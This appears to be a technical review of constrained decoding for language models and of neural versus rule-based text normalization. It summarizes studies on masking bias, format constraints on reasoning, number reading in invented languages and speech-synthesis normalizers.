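In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked Mixtral, an open language model, for a binary string that ends in 1, and it produced one about 90% of the time. When they added a grammar that accepts only 00000 and the five-digit binary strings that start with 1, the share of strings ending in 1 fell to 30%.

The model began with 0 about half the time, which was reasonable because "01" would have been a good answer to the request. But the grammar allows only one string that starts with 0, so the mask forced the model to complete 00000, which it would almost never have written on its own. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) calculates the effect for a model with no preference between 0 and 1. The grammar accepts 17 strings, so 00000 should have a probability of 1/17, but masking raises it to 1/2.

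Park and colleagues write the correct probability of the next token as:

```
Q(token | text so far)  ∝  P(token | text so far) · c(text so far + token)
```

P is the model's own probability, and ∝ means the program then rescales the results to add up to one. The factor c, called expected future grammaticality, is the probability that the model will end with a valid output if it writes freely from that point. In the first example, c is 0.01 for A and 1 for B. Masking leaves c at 0 where it is 0 and treats every other value as 1.

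Computing c is difficult because it is a sum over all possible continuations, and a language model's probabilities at each step depend on the whole text before it, so there is no shortcut. Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, estimates c from its own earlier outputs. It starts as ordinary masking. After each output, it uses the amount of probability the mask removed at each step to lower its estimates of c for the beginnings it has generated.

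In the paper's example, the model gives 0 a probability of 0.45 at every step, but gives the stop mark only 10⁻⁸ after 00000. Once the algorithm has generated 00000, it calculates c for a first digit of 0 as 0.45⁴ × 10⁻⁸, or about four in ten billion. After that, it almost never starts with 0.

Park and colleagues prove that these estimates converge to the correct values, but *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) reports that they can take thousands of samples to begin converging. That rules out the method for a program that needs one answer to one request. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model with the mask switched on and rewards good complete outputs. The model can then learn to avoid tokens like A, but this requires a training run.

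### Looking ahead with a simpler model

*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance of a valid ending before generation starts. Its smallest example is a model that writes three random binary digits under the constraint that exactly one is 1. The valid strings are 001, 010 and 100, and each should have a probability of 1/3. With masking, half of the outputs start with 1 and can only finish as 100, so 100 has a probability of 1/2 and the other two have 1/4 each.

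A finite automaton for this constraint needs to remember only whether a 1 has occurred. Working backwards from the end, a program can compute the probability of a valid ending from each state:

| Digits left | No 1 so far | One 1 so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

If the first digit is 0, two digits are left and no 1 has occurred, so the combined probability is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If the first digit is 1, the combined probability is 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. The correct probability of starting with 1 is therefore (1/8) / (1/4 + 1/8) = 1/3.

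The table can be this small because the toy model's probabilities never change. A real language model would need a separate row for every possible text. For this calculation only, Dang and colleagues therefore replace the language model with a hidden Markov model, a much simpler model of text. It moves between a fixed number of hidden states, and the current state alone determines the probabilities of the next token and the next state. They train it on two million samples generated by the language model. The table then needs one entry for each combination of hidden state, place in the automaton and number of tokens left.

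A hidden Markov model would write poor text by itself, but here it only has to estimate which beginnings tend to end well. The program combines the two models to choose the next token:

```
q(token)  ∝  P_LM(token | text so far)^w · P_HMM(token | text so far, valid ending)^(1 − w)
```

The exponent w, between 0 and 1, sets how much the language model counts.

Dang and colleagues also test a version without the hidden Markov model. This version only checks whether the output can still end validly within the token limit. For example, it blocks another opening bracket when too few tokens remain to close it, so the limit never cuts off an unfinished output.

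Neither version gives exactly the right probabilities, so the researchers add a correction called sequential Monte Carlo. The program writes several outputs, called particles, in parallel. At each step it weights every particle by how far the sampling has strayed from the language model's probabilities, then copies particles with high weights and drops those with low ones.

In the first example, with ordinary masking and ten particles, about nine would start with A and one with B. If the grammar rules out 99% of the probability at the next step after A, the nine A particles each get a weight of 0.01 and the B particle keeps a weight of 1. About 92% of the copies then come from the B particle, which is the correct share. But in 35% of runs, none of the ten particles starts with B, so there is no B particle to copy. Better guesses at the start make this rarer, so fewer particles are enough.

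Dang and colleagues compared the methods on function calls, database queries and short sentences that had to contain certain words. For the first two tasks they used Llama 3.1 8B. These are the results on 500 questions from Spider, a test in which the model translates a question into a database query:

| Particles | Ordinary masking | Token-limit check | With the hidden Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|
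| 1 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 56.2% |
| 4 | 65.4% | 66.8% | 67.9% |
| 8 | 67.2% | 69.0% | 69.1% |

Most of the improvement comes from using more particles, which helps ordinary masking too. With eight particles, looking ahead adds about two points (nine or ten questions out of 500), which could be partly luck. The hidden Markov model adds almost nothing to the simple token-limit check with eight particles, and it makes the results worse with one.

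On 1,000 function calls in JSON, ordinary masking with 16 particles got 69.7% right, and the full method got 71.6%. Some of this gain does not come from correcting distorted probabilities. With ordinary masking, 4.6% of the outputs still broke the format, which Dang and colleagues say partly explains its lower accuracy. Both of their own versions always satisfied the constraint.

The costs differ much more than the accuracy:

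| Method | Time per token, compared with no constraint |
|---|---|
| Ordinary masking | 1.08 times |
| Token-limit check | 1.10 times |
| Hidden Markov model with 1,024 states | 3.1 times |
| Hidden Markov model with 16,384 states | 10.2 times |

Each language model also needs its own hidden Markov model. On one graphics processor, generating the samples takes about two hours and training takes up to three more. For tasks like these, the token-limit check seems to give much more benefit for the computing time it needs.

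The method also accepts nondeterministic automata, in which one token may lead to several states. The database queries required a nondeterministic automaton, which had about 32,000 states, because the computer ran out of memory while building a deterministic one.

### Models that fill in many positions at once

Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks, predict a token for every blank at once, keep some of the predictions and repeat the process for the rest. Because they don't write from left to right, masking the next token doesn't work, and neither does masking each position separately. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) gives the example of a two-character number. Both "1." and ".1" are valid, so a full stop is allowed in either position, but a model that fills both positions independently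 may produce the invalid "..".

Their method instead samples all positions together, from only the sequences the automaton accepts. It works backwards through the automaton, much as in the table for binary digits. It needs no hidden Markov model because, within one step, the prediction for each position does not depend on what the model puts in the others. The probabilities are therefore exact at each step if the automaton is deterministic, but not over the whole process of many steps.

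A version that processed the sequence one position at a time more than doubled the running time. Dang and Ermon instead split the sequence into halves, then quarters and so on, and processed the parts in parallel, which reduced the overhead to 4%.

They tested the method on two open models. This table shows the accuracy of one of them, Dream-7B, on the "live" part of BFCL, a standard test of function calling:

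| Output format | Most probable tokens, no constraint | Most probable tokens, with constraint | Random sampling, no constraint | Random sampling, with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 63.9% | 71.5% | 22.3% | 69.0% |
| Python-like | 22.4% | 69.7% | 2.8% | 67.8% |

The constraint helps most where the model is worst at the format. With random sampling, only 31% of the unconstrained JSON outputs fitted the schema. The constraint helps much less when the main difficulty is not the format. When Dream-7B chose the most probable tokens, the constraint raised its accuracy by only 0.3 points on both mathematical word problems and database queries.

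In Countdown, a puzzle where the model must reach a target number using three given numbers, the constraint raised Dream-7B's accuracy from 53.6% to 100%. This result is less impressive than it looks, because the automaton allowed only solutions, meaning correct equations that ended in the target.

### Early answers and poor prompts

A required format can also lower accuracy without distorting any probabilities. It may leave the model no room to reason before it answers, or the prompt may explain the format too poorly for the model to respond correctly. Early experiments on reasoning did not separate these causes.

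Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, drew attention to the problem. They gave several models three reasoning tasks: school mathematics problems (a set called GSM8K), joining the last letters of several words, and tracking objects through a series of swaps. On the mathematics problems, a request for JSON with a particular schema often lowered accuracy sharply:

| Model | Free text | JSON, any schema | JSON, required schema |
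|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 87.0% | 23.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1% | 64.7% | 48.9% |

Masking can't explain these drops, because here the format was only an instruction in the prompt. Parsing errors may be part of the cause for Claude 3 Haiku, since Tam and colleagues report them in about 60% of its JSON answers on this task.

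"Let Me Speak Freely?" also tested JSON mode, a setting that makes a model produce JSON. On the last-letter task, GPT-3.5 Turbo did very badly in this mode, and every one of its responses gave the answer before the reasoning. A language model chooses each word based on the text before it, so reasoning written after the answer can't improve the answer. On classification tasks, where the model needs less reasoning and has a short list of options, JSON mode often did as well as free text or better.

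The strongest reply, *Say What You Mean*, came from Kurt at .txt, a company that specializes in structured generation. Kurt went through the prompts and recorded outputs. One JSON prompt for the last-letter task told Llama 3 8B that it "must use the tool" without mentioning JSON, naming a tool or giving a schema. The worked examples used two names, but all the questions had four.

Kurt wrote clearer prompts, put a reasoning field before the answer field and ran the same model again. Enforcing the format now helped slightly on all three tasks:

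| Task | Without enforcement | With enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 77% | 78% |
| Last letters | 73% | 77% |
| Shuffled objects | 41% | 44% |

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Constraining*, later found more mistakes in the original prompts. Some told the model to choose one of "four" options but listed seven. The examples for the shuffled-objects task included the sentence "The Norwegian man was boring", with the answer "race".

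Kurt's reply settles the question only for one small model. Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, reproduced the results for Llama 3 8B and then tried GPT-4o mini with similarly careful prompts. On mathematics and last letters, the format made little difference. On shuffled objects, the model got 95.1% right in free text and 89.8% with an enforced schema. When the prompt included three worked examples, the gap widened, with 92.7% right in free text and 65.9% with the schema, and Castillo could not close it by changing the prompts.

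### The cost of the request and the cost of the mask

To find out how much harm the mask does, an experiment has to keep the prompt the same and switch only the mask on and off. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, did this with six open models on mathematics, science questions and logic puzzles, in four formats:

| Condition | Outputs in a valid format | Correct answers |
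|---|---|---|
| Free text | not applicable | 61.5% |
| Prompt asks for a format | 55.7% | 57.3% |
| Same request, with a mask | 92.2% | 55.7% |

Asking for a format lowered scores by about four points, and enforcing it lowered them by less than two more. A perfect correction for the bias of masking could therefore have recovered only the smaller loss from enforcement. The models had 3 to 32 billion parameters and the formats were simple, so the proportions may differ for other model sizes or more complex formats.

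Occasionally the mask does far more damage. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano answered 88.9% of the mathematics problems correctly in free text and lost only 2.7 points when the prompt asked for XML. With an XML grammar enforced, it lost 59 points. It filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation. The older GPT-5 nano did not have this problem. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained the newer model for constrained JSON and that the training did not carry over to other formats.

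Newer commercial models mostly handled JSON well. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast scored slightly higher on average in JSON than in free text. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) seems to contradict this, since Haiku 4.5's score on hard mathematics problems fell from 88.7% to 52.5% when the prompt asked for JSON.

The schemas were very different, however. Lee and colleagues asked for some reasoning and an answer. Fan's schema also required a statement of the problem, the known values, the approach and a check of every step. When Haiku covered the same points in ordinary prose, it still got 80.7% right. Fan attributes much of the remaining loss to outputs cut off by the token limit. This is mainly a problem with the schema, and a shorter one or a higher limit should reduce it.

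The token limit doesn't fully explain the losses, since GPT-4o mini still lost 28 points with the same schema when it had four times as many tokens available. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost almost nothing. Fan concludes that formatting takes up capacity that a model near the limit of its ability needs for reasoning. This fits the results but is hard to test directly.

In Fan's clearest case of a model losing room to reason, GPT-4o mini solved 60% of the hard problems in free text but 10% when it had to respond with a function call. In the function calls, it wrote only the arguments, with no reasoning before them.

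### Reasoning first, then the constraint

If reasoning and formatting at the same time causes the harm, the model can reason first and format afterward. Lee and colleagues had the model answer in free text and then convert the answer in a second request. In 42 of 72 comparisons, this was significantly more accurate than asking for the format directly, and in two it was significantly less accurate. It takes roughly twice as many tokens.

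Nguyen and colleagues get a similar effect in one request. The model first writes without a mask. When it produces a trigger token, the program switches on a finite automaton that restricts the rest of the output to the required format.

Accuracy depends on what triggers the constraint. In one version, an opening brace could trigger it, since JSON objects start with one. But when the model wrote a brace in the middle of its reasoning, the constraint cut the reasoning short. On school mathematics, this version did more than 30% worse than one triggered only by the end-of-text token. The second version waited until the model generated that token, then made it add a JSON object with the final answer. This took 5 to 20 extra tokens, and the format was always valid.

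The table gives the accuracy of two small models without worked examples in the prompt:

| Task | Model | Free text | Format enforced throughout | Free text, then a second model | Constraint after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | Llama 3 8B | 66.2% | 48.9% | 74.7% | **77.9%** |
| | Gemma 2 9B | 82.7% | 84.2% | 86.5% | **86.9%** |
| Last letters | Llama 3 8B | 41.9% | 28.0% | 70.1% | **70.3%** |
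| | Gemma 2 9B | 9.3% | 39.0% | 56.8% | **58.4%** |
| Shuffled objects | Llama 3 8B | 1.0% | 15.7% | 27.0% | **39.2%** |
| | Gemma 2 9B | 10.0% | **50.5%** | 49.4% | **50.5%** |

The last two methods start from the same reasoning as the free-text version and differ from it only in how they obtain the final answer, so their improvement over free text does not come from better reasoning. Free text scored 1% mostly because the program couldn't find an answer in the expected form. In one example, the model correctly concluded that a dancer's partner was "Helga", but the question required a letter. The constraint made it write "A", the letter for Helga.

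The comparison with a format enforced throughout is also less impressive than it looks, because the 48.9% for Llama on mathematics is Tam and colleagues' old figure, from the prompts that Kurt criticized. With Kurt's prompts, the same model got 78% with the format enforced from the first token, almost the same as the 77.9% here. Kurt gave the model worked examples, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a good schema with a reasoning field can do as well on this task as unconstrained reasoning. On newer Qwen models, Nguyen and colleagues still found that enforcing the format throughout did worse than their method, though by a smaller margin.

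Reasoning first probably also reduces the bias of masking. Once the model has written out its conclusion, it gives most of the probability to one answer, so the mask distorts the probabilities very little.

Even free reasoning does not help if the grammar excludes the right answer. Nguyen and colleagues compared their method with CRANE, an earlier system that lets the model write freely but restricts the formulas in its reasoning to a grammar. That grammar left out the function `round()`, so the model could not write a correct formula for problems that required rounding. Their method, which let the model use any function, scored up to 32% higher. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) studies such mismatches in programming and reports that a constraint matching the language the task required helped a 2-billion-parameter model more than a 32-billion-parameter one.

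## Reading numbers aloud without a grammar, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.8

A constraint can only prevent errors that a model would otherwise make. Enforcing a schema changed nothing for the models that already produced a valid format every time, and a covering grammar would also be unnecessary if networks stopped misreading numbers. In their 2016 paper, Sproat and Jaitly challenged other researchers to train a network that doesn't make these errors.

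### The challenge from 2016 to 2022

The first attempts changed the design of the network. Pramanik and Hussain (2018), in *Text Normalization using Memory Augmented Neural Networks*, reasoned that reading a number takes a few algorithmic steps, which ordinary recurrent networks learn poorly. They used a network with a separate memory that it could read and write at each step, and hoped it would learn the steps a finite-state filter carries out. A simpler classifier first picked out the tokens that needed conversion. They trained the system on only 2% of the English data and 4% of the Russian. It still made some silly errors, but fewer than the 2016 network.

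Javaloy Bornás and García Mateos (2019), in *A Character-Level Approach to the Text Normalization Problem*, tried to make the errors detectable instead. They suspected that a network reads "I'm 12" as "I am thirteen" because it chooses whole words, so theirs wrote letter by letter. They report that a program can detect this network's errors, but the network could still write "thirteen" for 12 and spell it correctly. It got 92.74% of its test sentences right. The 2016 network's 99.8% was measured on single tokens, so the gap between the two is smaller than it seems.

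Sproat restated the challenge in 2022, after the neural network researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun had argued that AI does not need symbolic methods such as grammars. The task was to build a purely neural text normalizer that makes no unrecoverable errors in a language as complex as Russian. Adding cleanup rules for particular mistakes would not count, since the system would no longer be purely neural.

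Sproat did not expect more data to be enough. A network that has seen thousands of number names and still occasionally misreads one has learned only an approximation of the rule. Rare errors are also harder to find by testing. People learn numbers differently, from a few basic words, counting practice and explicit teaching, and it still takes them years. In one French study, 69% of sixth-graders could not write a number name like "seventeen million two thousand and fifty-eight" in digits.

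Sproat called finite-state constraints a crude way to supply the knowledge that people get from teaching and reference books. But he expected that neural methods would not always need them: "I would be surprised if, eventually, they could not solve it."

### GPT-4 against Kestrel

OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later, and Zhang, Bartley and colleagues at NVIDIA tested the models behind it on text normalization, without further training, in *A Chat About Boring Problems* (2023). (This is not the Zhang of Google's 2019 paper.) They prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 28 example sentences and their spoken forms, including at least two examples of each type of expression. For each test sentence, they generated 20 outputs and kept the most common one.

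The test was the standard English set of 7,551 sentences with Kestrel's labels. A program first discarded harmless differences from the labels, such as "August fourth" for "fourth of August". The researchers then judged the remaining differences by hand, and they judged Kestrel's labels in the same way wherever GPT-4 disagreed with them:

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Kestrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real errors | 264 | 108 | 174 |
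| Of these, unsuitable readings that keep the information | 173 | 64 | 143 |
| Of these, unrecoverable errors | not counted | 9 | 1 |
| Sentences without an error | 96.5% | 98.6% | 97.7% |

GPT-4 made 38% fewer errors than Kestrel but more unrecoverable ones, nine to Kestrel's one. If the two systems were equally likely to make an unrecoverable error, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 47 tries, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Lai and colleagues had counted a similar number, 11, for Duplex, a far smaller network, on the same sentences, although with different judges.

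These are some of the differences between GPT-4 and Kestrel:

| Input | GPT-4 | Kestrel |
|---|---|---|
| cd 004913 | c d four zero four nine one three | c d o o four nine one three |
| in 1893 - 94 | in eighteen ninety three ninety fourths | in eighteen ninety three - ninety four |
| more than rs.10, 00, 000, 00 | more than ten crore | more than ten rupees, oo, ooo, oo |
| student stories of 9/11 | student stories of nine eleven | student stories of nine elevenths |
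| it was originally mooted | it was originally suggested | it was originally mooted |

A grammar is meant to prevent errors like the first, where the output is a plausible catalogue number but the wrong one. The third error is milder than its label of "unrecoverable" suggests. A crore is ten million, and the digits without their misplaced commas make 100 million, or ten crore, so GPT-4 lost only the word "rupees". The researchers count only three of the nine errors as egregious, such as an output with an extra digit.

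Zhang, Bartley and colleagues conclude that unrecoverable errors are nearly gone and suggest removing the rest with a filter like those in Google's hybrid systems. A lattice of digit readings would have prevented the error in "004913", but not GPT-4's replacement of "mooted" with "suggested", because a covering grammar does not match ordinary words. To prevent that, the program would need a second rule that copies every ordinary word unchanged.

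Later models widened the lead over hand-written rules in overall accuracy. *PolyNorm* (Wong, Alshehri and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with the rule-based normalizer that Apple uses for Siri. The prompt included 80 to 100 examples per language, and the test covered 540 sentences in each of eight languages. GPT-4o did better than the rules in all eight. In English, its word error rate was 4.28%, against 9.84% for the rules. The smaller GPT-4o-mini did better than the rules in seven languages and slightly worse in Lithuanian, with 10.54% against 10.04%.

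Some of the errors counted against Siri were only differences in style. The test accepts "may twentieth twenty twenty three" for 05/20/2023 but rejects "the twentieth of may two thousand and twenty three". GPT-4o's prompt contained examples in the accepted style, whereas Apple had not adjusted Siri's rules to the test. Wong and colleagues also list a German house number as a mistake because the rules wrote it as three words, "fünf und vierzig", instead of one, although both sound the same. They do not count unrecoverable errors, so the comparison gives little evidence about whether GPT-4o still needs a filter.

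### Six invented number systems

Sproat continued to test language models after 2022 and found that they had mostly solved the task in English, perhaps only because they had seen many English numbers in training. They still made mistakes in languages with less text, even after extra training or with many examples in the prompt. For these languages too, nobody outside the companies that built the models knows what the training data contained.

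Li and Sproat therefore invented six number systems that no model could have seen. The systems share a basic vocabulary but differ in how they build longer names. Each has a counterpart in real languages, and together they range from very regular to fairly intricate:

| System | How it builds numbers | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Neoferulian | only sums and products of 1–9, 10, 100 and 1,000 | kei kero kei fotik sei |
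| Ferulian | special words for the teens and tens, as in English | kei kero keifti sei |
| Continental Ferulian | units before tens, as in German | kei kero sei pa keifti |
| Archiferulian | sounds change where tens and units meet | kei kero keifti ssei |
| Lurefian | "thousand two" for 2,000 but "one thousand" for 1,000, as in Igbo | kero kei keifti sei |
| Archilurefian | Lurefian with units before tens and further sound changes | kero kei sei pa keifti |

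For each system, the model received a few dozen examples covering 1 to 30, the remaining tens, and a few larger numbers such as 101, 200 and 20,000. It then had to name 500 random numbers between 1 and 999,999. If every number was equally likely, about 450 of the 500 had six digits, so the model had to combine patterns it had seen only separately.

In the reasoning condition, the model worked out the number system for itself and wrote down the names. In the coding condition, it wrote a program for the system and then ran it to produce the names. The model had no access to the answers and was told not to search the web.

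Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, got almost no names completely right with code, and its results by reasoning were very poor for three of the six systems. Claude Opus 4.8, released eight months later, made no errors on four systems and lost points only on Lurefian and Archilurefian.

Opus 4.8 needed even fewer examples than the roughly 300 used by Gorman and Sproat's finite-state method, and nobody had programmed the arithmetic into it. But Li and Sproat assume it had already learned from trillions of words, probably including descriptions of real number systems. They think the remaining problem is to learn the task without such resources, as children do.

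The coding condition still uses a grammar, because the program that Opus 4.8 wrote is one. People can inspect such a program and run it without the language model. Its mistakes would also be easier to find than those of a network, which can read thousands of numbers correctly and then swap two digits in the next one. A wrong rule makes a program misread every number that depends on it, as with Sonnet 4.5's programs, so a modest set of varied test numbers will usually expose the error.

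### The mistake was in the hand-written grammar

The errors on Lurefian and Archilurefian came from a bug in the grammar that Li and Sproat wrote to generate the answer key. They intended only the number one to come before "thousand", with every other multiplier after it, but the grammar put every multiplier that begins with the digit 1 in front, including 12, 150 and 163.

For 163,080 in Lurefian, the two versions were:

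```
Grammar:    eti molot chelfti vido   kero       telfti
            163                      thousand   80

Opus 4.8:   kero       eti molot chelfti vido   telfti
            thousand   163                      80
```

Opus 4.8 had inferred the rule the researchers meant to write. The examples for 100,000, 100,001 and 200,000 were also missing by mistake for these two systems, which made the actual rule harder to discover. The example for 10,000 may have hinted at it, since 10 also begins with 1. But Li and Sproat know of no real language with such a rule, and they conclude that Opus 4.8 performed the task perfectly in all six systems.

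The bug would also have caused errors if an engineer had built a covering grammar from the same rules and used it to filter Opus 4.8's output. For 163,080, the lattice would have contained only the faulty name, so the decoder would have replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The filter would have given the wrong name for about 11% of the numbers up to 999,999, the 110,000 whose thousands part begins with 1 but isn't 1 itself.

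Besides being grammatically odd, the faulty name could mislead listeners. In Lurefian, "kero telfti" by itself means 80,000, so a listener might take the name as 163 and 80,000 in the wrong order and understand 80,163.

The test would not have revealed any of this, because the answer key came from the same grammar. The filtered model would have scored 100%, and the filter would have appeared to correct the model's last errors. In Google's Russian experiments, faulty labels had made the filter look worse than it was. In both cases the scores were misleading because nobody had checked the labels by hand first.

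A grammar that is wrong for 11% of numbers might still have prevented more errors than it caused with a weak model, but when the model makes almost no errors, even a small flaw in the grammar causes more errors than the grammar prevents.

Li and Sproat call the problem solved only within the bounds of their tests, which are fairly narrow. By the rule of thumb for error-free tests, 500 correct answers are compatible with an error rate of up to 0.6%. For all six systems together, the limit is about 0.1%. The test also gave the model bare numbers, so the model did not have to decide whether "1/4" was a date, expand "mA" or choose a Russian case ending, all of which are part of the challenge Sproat set in 2022.

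### Speech models that never write out the words

Many newer speech systems have no separate text normalizer. They convert written text directly to sound, so they have to learn how to read "£5" along with everything else. Zhang and colleagues at Google warned in 2019 that such systems would be hard to correct. A covering grammar restricts strings of words, and a sound wave contains no words to compare with the lattice. If such a system misread a currency, its developers could only add more examples, which might not fix the error.

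Xiang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS*, describe a speech model from Alibaba that was first on a public leaderboard of voices in July 2026, in a statistical tie with one other model. Listeners there compare two recordings without knowing which system made them. The researchers also tested the model on 1,375 difficult written expressions in English and Chinese:

| Type of expression | Example | Correct in English | Correct in Chinese |
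|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, dates and times | 2023-12-01 | 78.2% | 84.2% |
| Money and finance | $4.8M | 82.8% | 43.7% |
| Abbreviations and mixed forms | CRISPR | 59.4% | 50.6% |
| Codes and addresses | V3.2.1 | 61.5% | 89.7% |
| Formulas, units and symbols | ΔG = ΔH − TΔS | 45.1% | 43.8% |
| All | | 65.7% | 68.7% |

One of the most popular voices misread about a third of these expressions, yet did better than the five other models tested. The best of those got 60.5% right in English and 59.3% in Chinese. The test contains only hard cases, so the error rate on a news article would be far lower. But more than a fifth of the English numbers, dates and times were also wrong, and those occur in almost every article.

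A speech recognizer transcribed each recording, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the transcript against a list of acceptable readings written by people. Gemini was told to ignore the recognizer's mistakes, but it could not always distinguish them from the voice's mistakes. Recognizers also often write numbers as digits, so "1983" in a transcript could stand for either "nineteen eighty three" or "one thousand nine hundred eighty three". Xiang and colleagues do not separate clumsy readings from unrecoverable ones.

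The 2019 objection still holds in practice for models of this kind, but it needs a small update. Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS contains a language model that generates 12.5 speech tokens per second from a fixed set of 59,049. A program could in principle mask some of these, as it masks text tokens, but it would need a grammar of all the token sequences that sound like "five pounds", in every voice and at every speed. Masking might still not be enough, because the part that produces the sound works from the language model's internal states rather than from the tokens.

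### Normalizing the text first

Developers can avoid this problem by converting the text to words before the speech model sees it. Manku, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *EmergentTTS-Eval*, tried this with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini TTS on 245 sentences full of web addresses, formulas, abbreviations and tongue twisters. A judge model compared each recording with one that the same speech model had made from the original text. With no change to the text, the speech model should win about half of these comparisons against itself:

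| Text given to the speech model | Comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Original text | 51.7% |
| Text converted by WeText, a rule-based normalizer | 50.1% |
| Text converted by GPT-4.1 mini | 76.7% |

The rules made no clear difference overall, but they ruined some sentences. WeText split "$1,890.125375" after the first decimal place, so the voice read 1,890.1 dollars and then 25,375 as a separate number. Other losses were a matter of taste. WeText turned "SQL" into "S Q L", which is correct, but the judge preferred "sequel".

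The language model improved the speech a great deal, though Manku and colleagues note that it also made some errors. Because the language model outputs text, a covering grammar could check that text before the speech model reads it, but the experiment did not include this combination.

Companies that sell speech models still use separate normalizers. According to the documentation page *Text normalization*, a normalization layer expands numbers, dates and currencies before Rime's speech models run. Cartesia's *Text normalization* advises customers who keep getting a wrong reading to write out the words themselves and turn off the normalizer.

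In a live conversation, a large language model may be too slow for this job. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *StreamTN*, note that a prompted model usually waits for most of the sentence and may also invent content. They trained a small, 0.6-billion-parameter model to convert Chinese text while a chatbot is still writing it. A setting determines how many tokens the model sees before it starts. If it sees too few, it may commit to a reading that the next word would have ruled out, but seeing more makes the listener wait longer.

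A larger language model, DeepSeek-R1-70B, produced the training labels for StreamTN. In a hand-checked sample, 98.2% of the labels followed the guidelines, but StreamTN may have learned recurring mistakes from the rest, as Google's networks did from Kestrel.

If a chatbot writes the text, it can also avoid expressions that need converting. In *Ready to Speak*, Thonet, Rozen and Besacier (2026) trained small language models to answer in words that a text-to-speech system can read directly, without symbols, abbreviations or web addresses. As few as ten training examples improved a coffee-shop assistant's answers. A token mask that forbids digits and currency signs could guarantee part of this format, but it could not ensure that the model states the right price. Training a chatbot this way does not help with existing text, such as a news article.

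### A grammar for Khmer

Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, is a good candidate for hand-written rules because it has no large collection of labelled examples. Before *THA* appeared in September 2026, the only published Khmer grammars for text normalization were Google's, which nobody had maintained since 2021. They also needed another program to split the text into words first. Khmer is written without spaces between words, and short number words occur inside ordinary ones. For example, the word for "two" is also the beginning of the word for "melodious".

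THA processes a whole line at once. Plain text has a weight of 1 per character, and a recognized expression such as a date has a total weight below 1, however long it is. The lowest-weight path therefore converts as much text as possible with as few expressions as possible. The grammar doesn't allow digits in plain text, so every number must be converted. A second transducer rejects any path in which an expression begins or ends in the middle of a syllable.

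THA gave the same reading as the older grammar for all 274 numbers on Google's list, apart from one spelling variant. A typical sentence takes 3.4 milliseconds on a laptop. There was no comparable test on ordinary written sentences because nobody has published a set with correct answers.

THA's developer, Seanghay Yath, tested the opposite direction more realistically, on 2,906 sentences with the numbers written as words. THA changed 158 of them, and Yath judged 153 of the changes correct. Three of the five errors came from misspelled units. Another was unrecoverable because Khmer uses the same word for the pound as a weight and as a currency, so a weight of 100 pounds became £100.

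Rules can also produce wrong numbers even when they work as designed. Khmer writers often use a dot to separate thousands, so THA reads 503.811 as 503,811. If the writer meant a decimal, the number spoken is a thousand times too large. Users can switch this rule off, but then the grammar misreads numbers in which the dot does separate thousands. A language model could use the rest of the sentence to determine which meaning is intended, and Yath suggests letting one choose among the grammar's readings, as NVIDIA's 2022 system does.

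Yath did not compare THA with a language model, so it is unclear whether Khmer still needs the rules. Opus 4.8's success with invented languages suggests that a lack of examples is less of an obstacle than it was. But number names are only one of the 17 types of expression THA reads, and a grammar that runs in milliseconds on a laptop is much cheaper to run than a frontier model.

As with Lurefian, an independent check was needed to find a mistake in the grammar. The Khmer word for "seven" literally means "five-two", and some people spell its second half as they pronounce it. An early version of THA did not include this spelling, so when it converted "seventeen" to digits, it recognized only the "five" and wrote 15, followed by the leftover letters. Yath's own test cases all used the standard spelling, and he found the mistake only when he tried Google's.
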